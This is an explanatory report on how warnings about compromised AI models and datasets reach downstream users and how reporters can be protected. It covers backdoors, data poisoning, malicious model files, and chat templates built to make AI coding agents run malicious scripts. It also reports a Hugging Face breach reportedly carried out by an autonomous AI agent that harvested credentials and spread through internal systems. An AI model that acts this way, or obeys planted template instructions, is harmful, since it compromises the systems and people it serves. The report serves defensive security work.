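# Warning Downstream Users of Compromised AI Models and Datasets While Protecting the Reporter

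## What is a compromised model or dataset, and who is downstream of it?

People who build AI systems usually start with models and datasets that others have published, adapt them, and build products on the result. Much of this sharing happens through model hubs, sites where anyone can publish and download such files. The largest is Hugging Face, which had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on a tool for identifying which models were made from which others.

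In this report, an artifact is a distributed file or set of files that holds a model, a dataset or the code shipped with them. An artifact is compromised if someone has altered or built it so that using it causes harm its user did not agree to, or if it contains material that is illegal to hold. Its downstream users are everyone who downloads, adapts, redistributes or runs it or anything made from it. They need a warning when a compromise is discovered, but the publisher usually has no list of them. The reporter is the person who finds the compromise and tells someone, and may be an outside researcher or one of the publisher's employees. Either may face a lawsuit, an account ban or dismissal for reporting the compromise.

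### From training data to product

When a developer builds a language model to publish, the first people involved gather the training data, much of it text that an automated crawler has copied from web pages. They do not know who wrote most of these pages. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, describes how an attacker can exploit this by putting harmful examples on a page and waiting for the crawler to copy it.

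A training team then uses the data to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. According to the guide, different teams typically handle initial training, later adjustment and deployment, with separate storage in between, so an insider with access to that storage could change a checkpoint before the next team uses it.

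Once the developer uploads the finished checkpoint to a hub, the model is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download its weights, though often not its training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records and found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Most people who download a model today therefore cannot check what data it was trained on, even if they have the skill.

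A second developer then fine-tunes the downloaded model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. The result may be a whole new checkpoint or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only alongside the original model. Merging folds an adapter into the original weights or combines several models into one. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, so the file is smaller and the model runs on cheaper hardware. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one without copying any weights. All of these methods produce derived models, and the record of which model came from which is called their lineage.

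A single project can release several of these forms. *Pramana* (2026), which trained language models to reason in the style of a school of Indian logic, published an adapter in one repository and a merged model in another, along with 4-bit quantized copies for Ollama, a program that runs models on personal computers. Someone who uses the 4-bit copy may never see the adapter or the original model.

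The person who makes the compressed copy often has no connection with the developer. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. An online group, lmstudio-community, had the largest share of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025, with 16.4%, ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 9.6%.

The chains can also be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees for 1.86 million models from the labels uploaders had attached. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants across five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's checkpoint (five fine-tunes, the rest quantized copies), and all the later generations descended from two of the fine-tunes. IBM could look up its 18 direct descendants fairly easily, but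 a user four generations down may not know that the model began at IBM.

At the end of the chain, a software developer writes the model's name into a program and ships it as an app. Customers generally do not know which model the app contains, and the people who gathered the training data are unaware of the app.

People in the middle of the supply chain often seem to know little about where their models came from. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Undocumented base models were an obstacle for 40% of publishers and 45% of users. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and they probably care more about documentation than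 most, so the true share who trace lineage may well be lower. Companies seem to be no better informed. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British white paper by Plexal and GCSCC, reports that 78% of workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their own organisation's AI supply chain, though only 18 people completed its survey.

### Four kinds of compromise

**Loading a model file can run malicious code.** Many checkpoints use pickle, a Python format that can store instructions as well as numbers. Loading the file runs those instructions, which can steal passwords or install other software before the model is used. The model may still work perfectly. Deleting the file prevents it from infecting the machine again but doesn't undo the damage already done, so a user who has loaded it needs to clean or rebuild the machine and replace any passwords and access keys stored there.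 A newer format, safetensors, avoids this danger by storing only the weights.

A scanner's flag on such a file is weaker evidence than it looks. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scanner had flagged. The one that appears most often in public code is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for its own software tests. A flagged file does little harm unless someone loads it unsafely, but unsafe loading seems to be common. The researchers examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model by a route relevant to the flag, and judged that 553 had no adequate safeguard in force.

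**Behaviour trained into the weights.** A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) gives the example of a face-recognition system that fails when someone wears a certain pair of glasses. This kind of backdoor makes the product's decisions unsafe but does not compromise the computer it runs on. The user has to stop using the model, then either replace it with one from a trusted source or retrain from a clean checkpoint. They may also have to review decisions the product has already made. Further fine-tuning does not reliably remove the problem, since some backdoors survive it.

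Users would struggle to find a backdoor themselves. When respondents to the survey by Ajibode and colleagues suspected a flaw in a parent model, they relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on checking its dependencies. Such testing is a sensible way to look for bias, but it could easily miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model passes every test that doesn't include the trigger.

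**Poisoned training examples.** Data poisoning means planting examples in a dataset so that models trained on it misbehave. In Lohn's simplest case, someone relabels pictures of fighter jets as passenger jets; subtler versions leave every label correct and alter the images slightly. Poisoning is one common way to create a backdoor, but the warning has to reach different people, because the dataset is harmless to open and the damage appears later in models that have other names and often other owners. Deleting the dataset does not change a model already trained on it. The model's owner has to remove the bad examples and train again, which may be expensive even if there are very few of them.

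**Illegal content in a dataset.** The most serious case is sexual imagery of children, which automated collection can sweep up. Investigators found such imagery in 2023 in a widely used set of image links. Possession is itself a crime in most countries, and every further copy harms the child in the picture. Nobody should open the files to check them or send a sample to a colleague, even though a careful engineer might normally do so. The user should stop all processing and report to the police or to a designated body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Taking legal advice before deleting anything is wise, since investigators may need the material. An image generator trained on the material may also be able to produce more of it.

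Along with the weights, people download wrapper code, which prepares the user's question for the model and tidies up the answer, and metadata files, which hold the settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) showed that changes to these files can alter what a user sees without any change to the original developer's weights. A user who checks only the weights against the official copy can therefore miss a compromise.

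### Why a warning travels badly

Ordinary software has a fairly good warning system. Each project keeps a list of the packages it depends on, with version numbers. When someone publishes an advisory (a notice that names a faulty component and tells its users what to do), automatic tools check the list against it and alert the developer, who installs the corrected version. Nguyen and colleagues found that equivalent tools for models do not exist or are immature. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of everything that went into a system, could supply the missing dependency list if developers filled it in.

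Removing a model from its hub stops new downloads but does not remove the copies people already have. Nguyen and colleagues followed one flagged model, a sentiment classifier called distilbert-student, which had about 655,000 downloads. The warning stayed on the model's own page, but they found the model's name in 449 code repositories and 82 web applications. Five repositories shipped it inside container images, the sealed bundles that companies install on their servers. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had moved to the safer file format.

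Derived models also carry new names and new contents. Security teams usually identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the contents, which changes completely if a single bit changes. A hash can therefore identify exact copies of a model but not models derived from it. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports compressing one merged model into the same 4-bit format six times, using five independent programs, with no two results matching bit for bit. An advisory that lists hashes would need one for every variant, including those the reporter has never seen.

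A user also can't easily check a compressed copy by remaking it from the source. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) audited 198 repositories of quantized models and found none that recorded the software version and build settings needed to do so. The audit covered only the files' metadata and model cards (the pages that describe a model on a hub), so the makers may still have those details. Lineage labels could help, but they are voluntary, and *modelDNA* cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face had no documented parent.

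A backdoored model often can't be patched like ordinary software, because the behaviour is spread across a great many weights and there is no single faulty line of code to correct. Without a patch, somebody has to produce a replacement model, and then everyone who fine-tuned the old one has to repeat that work on the new one. Following an advisory to stop using a model therefore takes far more work than installing a software update.

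The publisher of a compromised model or dataset may be the attacker. Software security customarily uses coordinated disclosure, in which the reporter first tells whoever can fix the flaw and tells the public later, on an agreed timetable. This works when the publisher is innocent, for instance when an outsider has replaced a sound model with malware, a risk that *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) discusses. If the publisher planted the malware, early notice gives them time to delete the repository and upload it again under another name. *Position* proposes that publishers sign their models cryptographically, which would expose tampering by outsiders but would not help against a publisher who signs a malicious file.

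### Evidence and the reporter's safety

A warning system for AI must therefore do two things. It must trace exposure, which means finding and warning those who received the compromised artifact or something made from it, and it must protect the reporter. These goals conflict because a warning needs evidence to be believed, and the evidence may reveal its source. Without evidence, a company will not withdraw a working product, since anyone, including a competitor, can claim that a popular model is dangerous.

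An anonymous warning is more convincing for some compromises than for others. If a public file contains malicious code, the reporter can give the repository, version and hash, and any competent analyst can download the file and check. The reporter's name adds little, so an anonymous warning can be nearly as convincing as a signed one.

A backdoor is much harder to disclose safely. The persuasive evidence is the trigger itself or an internal record of how someone planted the backdoor. If only six employees know the trigger, the employer will know once it is published that one of them talked. If the evidence is a training log or a screenshot, file names, timestamps and the record of who opened the document can reduce the number of suspects further. Publishing the trigger also lets anyone use it against products that still contain the model.

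For poisoned data, the main difficulty is showing who is exposed. An outsider may be able to prove that a public dataset contains planted examples by comparing it with an older copy, but often only a company's staff know which private models it trained on that dataset. With illegal images, the reporter cannot lawfully share the evidence at all, and describing how they verified the find may amount to admitting possession.

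Removing identifying details protects the source but weakens the warning. A notice that "some models" from a certain company may be unsafe gives downstream users nothing to search for, especially if the copy in their product has a different name. A trusted intermediary could examine the full evidence in private and publish only what users need in order to act. That would ease the conflict, but users would have to rely on a judgment they cannot check, and the intermediary would hold the information that could identify the reporter.

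## Who was warned in past cases?

In four of the five cases below, somebody told the public within a few days of finding the problem. The warning was almost always a blog post, which news sites then repeated. Only Hugging Face, after its July 2026 breach, said it would contact affected people directly, meaning parties whose data the intruder might have reached. Nobody in any of the five cases seems to have had a list of the people who had downloaded the files.

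### PyTorch-nightly, December 2022

PyTorch is an open-source library that many researchers use to build and train neural networks. Its developers publish a stable version every few months and a "nightly" build of the latest code for people who want to test changes early. In late December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software, under the same name as a component the nightly build needed. Linux users who installed the nightly build with the standard installer from 25 to 30 December got the malicious package, which copied access keys and other files from their machines and sent them to an outside server.

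The PyTorch team says it learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December and published a notice the next day. It withdrew the affected builds, renamed the component and asked PyPI to delete the fake package. A person who claimed responsibility told the news site BleepingComputer that the package was security research with no malicious purpose. They also said they had reported the weakness on 29 December to Facebook, where PyTorch began, which would make the person who caused the harm the first to report it.

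The notice was unusually easy to act on. It gave the dates, operating system and installation method involved, so most readers could tell within a few seconds that they were not affected. It also included a command to check a machine for the malicious file, and stated that users of the stable version did not need to do anything.

Press reports at the time put the downloads at more than 2,300. The PyTorch team relied on its blog and the press to reach those users over a New Year weekend. People whose systems installed the package automatically were the most likely to miss the notice. Many companies have servers that fetch the newest build every night and test their own software against it, and a container image built during those five days would have kept the malicious copy after PyTorch withdrew it.

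### LAION-5B, 2023 to 2024

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in March 2022, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used the list to download pictures for training image generators. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained early versions on part of the dataset.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, began looking for sexual imagery of children in the dataset in September 2023. David Thiel, who led the work, relied on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material, and on the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which could lawfully verify suspected matches. On 20 December 2023 he reported 3,226 suspected entries, 1,008 of which outside parties had confirmed. Stanford passed the links to the Canadian centre and to the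 National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day before the Stanford report appeared and nearly 21 months after it had published LAION-5B. LAION said the withdrawal was temporary, and its statement dealt mainly with its own copy. The advice to people who already held the data came from Thiel, who recommended in the report that they delete training sets derived from LAION-5B or work with an intermediary to clean them. He also recommended that distributors withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible.

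Eight months later, on 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, from which it had removed 2,236 links using lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and Stanford. It urged every laboratory still using the old version to switch. It also explained that people with datasets derived from LAION-5B could compare them with the new release and delete whatever LAION had removed, which spared them from looking at any images.

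For those eight months, a laboratory that had downloaded the pictures had to either delete a large, expensive collection or risk possessing illegal images. The August notice was also useful only to people who knew their data came from LAION. A researcher who had downloaded a subset under another name had little reason to read it, and people who used an image generator trained on the data had even less.

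### The fake privacy filter, May 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. Someone then published an imitation on Hugging Face as Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to The Hacker News (2026), the impostor copied OpenAI's entire description word for word. The page also told users to run a file. On Windows, the file installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently.

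HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found the imitation repository on 7 May. It told Hugging Face's security team and published an advisory the same day, while the repository was still on the site's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), updated early on 8 May, records that Hugging Face had removed it, so removal took less than a day. HiddenLayer had little reason to wait for the removal before warning users, because the repository's publisher was the attacker.

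Because HiddenLayer published so quickly, its earliest readers got weaker advice. On the afternoon of 7 May, it advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to disconnect the machine from sensitive networks, change any credentials the machine could access and run a full antivirus scan. By the next morning, HiddenLayer had analysed the malware further and recommended wiping the machine rather than cleaning it. It also advised users not to log into anything from the machine before wiping it, and to treat browser sessions as stolen even if they had never saved a password. Someone who read the advisory on the first day, ran a scan and found nothing could reasonably have thought they were finished, and a blog has no way to notify earlier readers that its advice has changed.

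The update also listed six more repositories with nearly identical malicious code, uploaded on 24 April from a different account under names that suggested versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and other well-known models. Their users had been exposed for up to two weeks before anyone warned them, and they could tell that the warning concerned them only from a list near the end of a technical post about something else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* brought the news to a wider audience, but its headline was about the OpenAI imitation, so someone who had downloaded a fake DeepSeek model could easily have skipped it.

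Neither HiddenLayer nor the press mentioned any message from Hugging Face to people who had downloaded the files. Casual users who found the model on the trending list, ran it once and don't follow security news were probably never warned. A place on the trending list was also most likely to attract these users.

### Hugging Face's own breach, July 2026

Two months later, Hugging Face had to warn users about a breach of its own systems. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing servers, then collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion early the following week, and the company published a notice on Thursday 16 July. It did not yet know whose AI system had carried out the attack. On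 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. It said it would contact affected parties directly as required, and asked everyone else, as a precaution, to replace their access tokens (the passwords that programs use to reach an account) and review recent account activity. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company had also reported the incident to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists.

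Hugging Face can reach its account holders when it knows which of them an incident affects. After an earlier breach exposed secrets stored in Spaces, which hosts users' applications, the company emailed the affected users, according to BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets*. It could do this because each secret belonged to an account with an email address. People can download most public model files without an account, so the company may have no email address for them.

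For downstream users, the most important part of the July notice was that Hugging Face had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages and container images, which Help Net Security quotes it as having "verified clean". The difference is understandable, since a company can check its own packages far more easily than millions of files uploaded by others. But users who wanted more assurance about a file had to compare it with a copy or hash saved before the breach, and many would have had neither.

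As of 20 July, Hugging Face had not publicly shared its indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could search for in their own records. An outside company could therefore change its tokens that week but could not check whether the same intruder had entered its systems. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, according to Fortune. The investigation was still under way on 29 July, when OpenAI (2026) said that it was working with the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to establish what its models had done, including any effect on other third parties.

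The notice probably missed tokens that nobody was looking after. A former employee's script may keep using an old token for years, and the person now responsible for it may not know it connects to Hugging Face.

### Malspark's five models, November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Malspark, a security research group, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, names the researcher as Düzgün. The models used GGUF, a common file format for running language models on personal computers. Most of their names advertised them as "uncensored".

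ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), which summarises Malspark's report in detail, attributes the five models to two accounts. One account, Mir2k, attached a Windows trojan to two model files, in a place that the software for running models does not read. It then altered the chat template, a small script that formats the conversation between user and model, so that each reply began with a command. A user who pasted this command into their terminal would start the trojan. The other account, timdedid, published three models whose templates were designed to make AI coding agents download and run a malicious script. Loading a model was not enough to run the trojan or the script.

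Accounts differ on whether the earliest Mir2k files contained the trojan. According to ThreatRoundup, Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November with the trojan already in the model files, but the templates were harmless until they changed on 26 November, the day of Malspark's scan. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃's report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes the early files as completely clean. ThreatRoundup's version follows Malspark's technical findings more closely and is safer to act on. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November would have the trojan without the instruction that starts it, and should still delete the file.

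Malspark published its report on 27 November, when all five models were still online. HiddenLayer's public warning also came before removal. 黃 reports that Hugging Face removed all five by 29 November after receiving a notification, but does not say who sent it. By then downloads had risen from 2,428 to 2,807. Some of the extra 379 may have come from researchers collecting samples, but others could have come from ordinary users who had not seen the warning.

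Ollama's own model library also had a copy under a slightly different name, which a removal from Hugging Face does not affect. ThreatRoundup listed the copy, but 黃's account of the removal covers only the five on Hugging Face. Ollama users are therefore the least likely to have been warned.

Other safeguards would not have made up for a missed warning. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files, according to ThreatRoundup. The safetensors format would not have been a complete defence either. It leaves no room for a program at the end of the file, but Spectrum Security analysts cited by 黃 point out that its users still depend on a separate template, which an attacker can alter in the same way. Malspark released a free scanner that checks a model without running it and can produce a clean copy with the same weights, so people who had heard the warning could act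 on it without losing the model.

### What the download counts measure

The largest download count in these cases is also the least reliable. HiddenLayer reported that the fake privacy filter had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but judged that figure almost certainly inflated. Its main evidence was that 657 of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository had names following one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. This is good evidence that the likes were fake and makes fake downloads likely too, but it does not show how many downloads were fake. HiddenLayer did not estimate the number of real users, which could be a few hundred or ten thousand.

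Attackers have an obvious reason to inflate the count. The repository reached first place on the trending list, where more people would see it and assume it was safe because it was popular. The count is also often the only public measure of how many people need a warning, so when it is inflated, responders have to guess that number.

Malspark's 2,428 downloads look more believable, but the title of its report goes too far in calling them "victims". The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 downloads and the three timdedid models for 482. The total includes people who downloaded a Mir2k model before its template changed. Even after the change, the trojan could harm only Windows users who pasted in the command. No published figure shows how many of the people who downloaded the models ran anything.

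In another campaign that autumn, downloads may have far exceeded infections. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of the Qwen2 model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model, only a script that installed hidden cryptocurrency-mining software. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 and warned that the download count was not a count of infected servers. The researchers saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

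Download counts can also be too low. A company may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of servers, and Hugging Face's counter does not include people who got the model from Ollama or from a colleague. A reporter can use the count to argue that a case is urgent, but not to identify whom to warn.

### How long removal lasted

Hugging Face removed the fake privacy filter within a day and Malspark's five models within about two days of publication. Other reports to the company had slower or less complete results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* describes 42 fake login pages that Aikido Security found on the site and reported on 16 October 2026. All were offline by 29 October, so some may have stayed up for nearly two weeks after the report. These were web pages, which a hub may treat differently from model files.

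Sometimes the hub labels a file and leaves it available. On 5 May 2026, Hala Ali reported a model that ran malicious code when loaded. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) lists the model as flagged unsafe but still publicly accessible at the time. Only people who visit the model's page see such a label.

Attackers also come back, so an advisory that names one repository goes out of date quickly. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope deleted the accounts behind the first wave of fake Qwen2 models, but 19 more repositories appeared within days, according to Antipov. When Pluto published its analysis, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular model, but a copy under another account was still available.

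### The five cases compared

| Case | Who found it, and whom they told | Time to removal | Who warned users, and how | Probably never reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch-nightly, 2022 | Uploader says they told Facebook; PyTorch team learned on 30 December | About a day after the team learned | PyTorch, by blog post | Owners of automated build servers and old container images |
| LAION-5B, 2023–24 | Stanford; told child-protection bodies | Offline the day before the report; clean version eight months later | Stanford's report, then LAION's blog | Holders of renamed subsets; users of trained models |
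| Fake privacy filter, May 2026 | HiddenLayer; told Hugging Face | Under a day | HiddenLayer, by blog post; press | Casual users; users of the six related repositories |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Hugging Face; told law enforcement | Not applicable: no evidence of altered public models | Hugging Face, by blog post; direct contact promised to affected parties | Owners of forgotten tokens |
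| Malspark's five models, November 2026 | Malspark; someone notified Hugging Face | About two days after publication | Malspark, by blog post; press | Users of the Ollama copy |

Somebody found and chose to publish each of these cases, so they probably make detection and warning look better than they usually are. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports on two malicious models that had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months because their files were damaged in a way that defeated the hub's scanner. Of the 42 fake login pages that Aikido found, 23 were more than a year old. Pluto's researchers discovered the first wave of fake Qwen2 models only because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account, and nobody knows how many other attackers avoided such a mistake.

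Malspark's unusually broad scan of 3.27 million repositories may have missed malicious ones beyond the five it found, because it looked for suspicious templates and programs hidden in model files and could not have found a backdoor in the weights. The five cases involved malicious code, altered templates and illegal images, all of which an outsider can detect by examining files or comparing them with known material. None involved a backdoor or data poisoning.

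The cases also provide little evidence about how to protect reporters. HiddenLayer, Stanford and Malspark worked from public data and published under their own names, and Hugging Face reported a breach of its own systems. Only the person who uploaded the PyTorch package stayed anonymous, and their greatest risk came from the upload itself. No employee had to decide whether to reveal a compromise that their employer wanted to keep quiet. If an employee has faced that choice and stayed silent, there would be no advisory to study.

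## How can people who downloaded or built on the files be found?

Nobody has a complete list of the people who use a public model. The hub has the most information because it serves the downloads, but it mostly shows publishers download counts rather than names. Anyone can search public code for projects that mention the model and then contact their owners. Companies that use the model in private code have to work out from a public notice that they are affected, which they can do only if they know which models they run.

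| Where to look | What it identifies | Who can see it | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub's download records | An account, or an internet address if the person was not logged in | The hub | People who got a copy elsewhere |
| Access list of a gated repository | A named person with an email address | The publisher | Colleagues who received the files second-hand |
| Public code search | A project and its owner | Anyone | Private code |
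| Package and container registries | A package and its maintainer | Anyone, if the package is public | People who installed the package |
| Hosted demos | An application and its owner | Anyone | Visitors to the application |
| Bills of materials | A product that contains the model | The supplier and its customers | Products without one |

### What the hub knows

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company counts a model download whenever its servers receive a request for a particular file in the repository, by default a small settings file. Checking the file without fetching it also counts, so a program that checks for updates every time it starts could add hundreds of downloads by itself. For datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the company counts everything fetched from one IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) within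 five minutes as a single download, so ten researchers who share a university's address could count as one.

Publishers on a paid plan can see daily totals for each repository. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* also describes an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan that exports one line for every request. Each line gives the time, repository, country, region or city, and the software that made the request. It replaces the person's name with a hash of their account ID or, if they were not logged in, of their IP address. A publisher with this add-on could learn, for example, that 300 accounts fetched a bad checkpoint while it was online and that 40 of them were in Brazil, but could not write to any of them.

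Hugging Face itself could probably email people who were logged in when they downloaded, since it must have the account ID in order to hash it. ConductAtlas' *Automatic Collection of Session, IP, and Device Data*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes Hugging Face's privacy policy as saying that the company records IP addresses, login information and the date and location of each session. The page notes that the policy gives no retention period for session, IP or device data, so it is unclear how far back Hugging Face could go. If it deletes download records after a few months, they would be of little use in a case like LAION-5B, which was available for nearly 21 months before its withdrawal.

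Hugging Face's documentation describes no feature for messaging everyone who has downloaded a repository. The company may still be able to do it, and online claims that it can't are unverified. The alerts described in Hugging Face's *Notifications* go to people who watch the publisher's account, have taken part in a discussion on the repository, or are mentioned by name in one. Users cannot watch a single repository, so someone who wants news of one model has to follow everything its publisher does.

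Opening a discussion on the compromised repository notifies the publisher's followers, and mentioning a user by name reaches that person even if they have muted the repository. A reporter who has found twenty derived models could therefore mention all their owners in one post. But if the publisher is the attacker, the post also warns them and reveals the reporter's account name.

Another option is to build the warning into the software that downloads models. Many AI libraries fetch models through the same few Hugging Face download functions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest having these functions display a warning, or require approval, when a program requests a flagged model. This would reach people in private companies whom no outsider could identify. It would miss machines that use a saved copy without contacting the hub, and a warning in an unattended server's log may go unread.

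European privacy law probably allows a hub to email its own users about a compromised download. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally treats IP addresses and account records as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to use them. One basis is a "legitimate interest", and the regulation's introductory text cites network and information security as an example. Hugging Face's policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, lists "security control" among the company's legitimate interests.

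Giving the list of downloaders to the publisher or an outside reporter would be harder to justify, because the hub could send the warning itself without revealing anyone's name. The GDPR also forbids companies to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires. A hub that kept download records for years would have to justify keeping them, and the records would also show which researchers had examined whose models.

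### Looking inside a company

A company that hears about a bad model may want to know which of its staff downloaded it, but Hugging Face's tools for administrators do not show this. *Download Analytics* shows how much data each member of an organisation has downloaded and the date of their last download, but not which repositories the data came from. *Audit Logs* records events such as new members, changed settings and deleted repositories, but not members' downloads.

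The company has to search its own machines instead. Hugging Face's standard Python library saves downloads in a cache, in folders named after the model and its version, and an administrator can search for these folders. People sometimes move or rename files, so a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a download.

Some companies route downloads through their own server. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* explains how to do this with Artifactory, its product for storing software packages. If staff log in to the server, its records may show who downloaded the model, although companies can also allow anonymous use. The hub's records presumably identify only the company's server, not individual employees. If the server has saved a copy of the model, it may keep supplying it after the hub removes the original.

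### Access lists

To download from a gated repository, people must log in and agree to share their contact details with the publisher. The publisher can then export a list with each person's username, full name and email address, the time of their request and whether it succeeded, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. Publishers can also ask for other details, such as the person's company and country. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes a similar report for datasets.

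With this list, an honest publisher could email everyone it had given access on the day it discovered a compromise. Privacy law should be a small obstacle, since users agreed to share their details with the publisher and would expect a security warning. They did not agree to share those details with an outside reporter, so the publisher should send the warning itself.

The list of people who requested access to a gated Hugging Face repository includes some who never downloaded the files and omits anyone who got them from a colleague. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so the only contact at a company may be an engineer who has since left. Gating is also off by default, and a publisher who turns it on after a compromise learns nothing about earlier downloads.

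Gating every model would make warnings easier to send, but it would also show malicious publishers who requested access to their models. A researcher who wants to examine a suspicious gated model must first share a username and email address with its publisher. The risk of being identified is greater for an employee who uses a work account to check their own company's model.

### Searching public code

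An outsider can find some downstream projects without the hub's download records, as Nguyen and colleagues did. They started with 16,977 models that had been flagged by January 2026 by Protect AI, a security company whose scanner Hugging Face uses. They searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for each model's exact name and recorded any packages that the matching repositories published. On Hugging Face, they searched the code of Spaces and read the labels that link models to the models they were built from.

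| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | What used or mentioned them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Hosted applications (Spaces) | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |
| Lineage labels on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned models |

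The other 13,220 flagged models did not appear in the GitHub search. Some may have no users, and others may be used only in private code, but the search cannot show which.

Most matches lead to someone a reporter can contact. A GitHub repository has an owner, who usually accepts public bug reports, and a Space belongs to a Hugging Face account. The people who use the resulting software are much harder to reach. For PyPI, the index involved in the PyTorch case, the Python Software Foundation's *Privacy Notice* says that the public dataset of download records contains no personal information. A reporter can use the dataset to count downloads of an affected package but has to ask the maintainer to warn the people who installed it.

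A mention of a model does not prove that anyone runs it. The most-mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is Hugging Face's tiny test model. Other mentions may be in example code or in programs nobody uses any more. The package figures are even weaker evidence of use, because Nguyen and colleagues linked packages to models through the repository that published each package and do not report checking the packages themselves.

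The search also did not cover private code or other model hubs, and it could not find programs that assemble a model's name while they run. Nguyen and colleagues say their figures probably understate exposure. That seems right for the total number of projects that use these models, but the 5,040 repositories may not all be in danger.

"Flagged" means only that a scanner found something suspicious. Nguyen and colleagues once describe the files of distilbert-student, their main example, as confirmed malicious, but in their ethics appendix they treat flags as signs of risk, not proof of bad intent. The paper's reviewers also noted that it offers no evidence that anyone could exploit the uses it identified. The findings mostly concern files that may run code when loaded. The researchers compared 289 flagged models with the code that used them, and none of the flags was for a backdoor. The scanner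 does not cover data poisoning.

### Tracing one model

An advisory has to give a model's full name so that developers can search their code for it. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, shortened lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student to Distilbert-student for convenience, and a developer who searched for the shortened name would find nothing.

An analyst would first need to examine the file safely, since nobody has shown that it is harmful. If it proved malicious, the reporter could start with the 594 mentions in 449 GitHub repositories, then add the owners of 82 Spaces and 24 fine-tuned models. That gives at most 555 owners to contact, for a model with about 655,000 downloads. The download figure counts requests, not people, so the search covers a larger share of users than these numbers suggest, but there is no way to tell how much larger.

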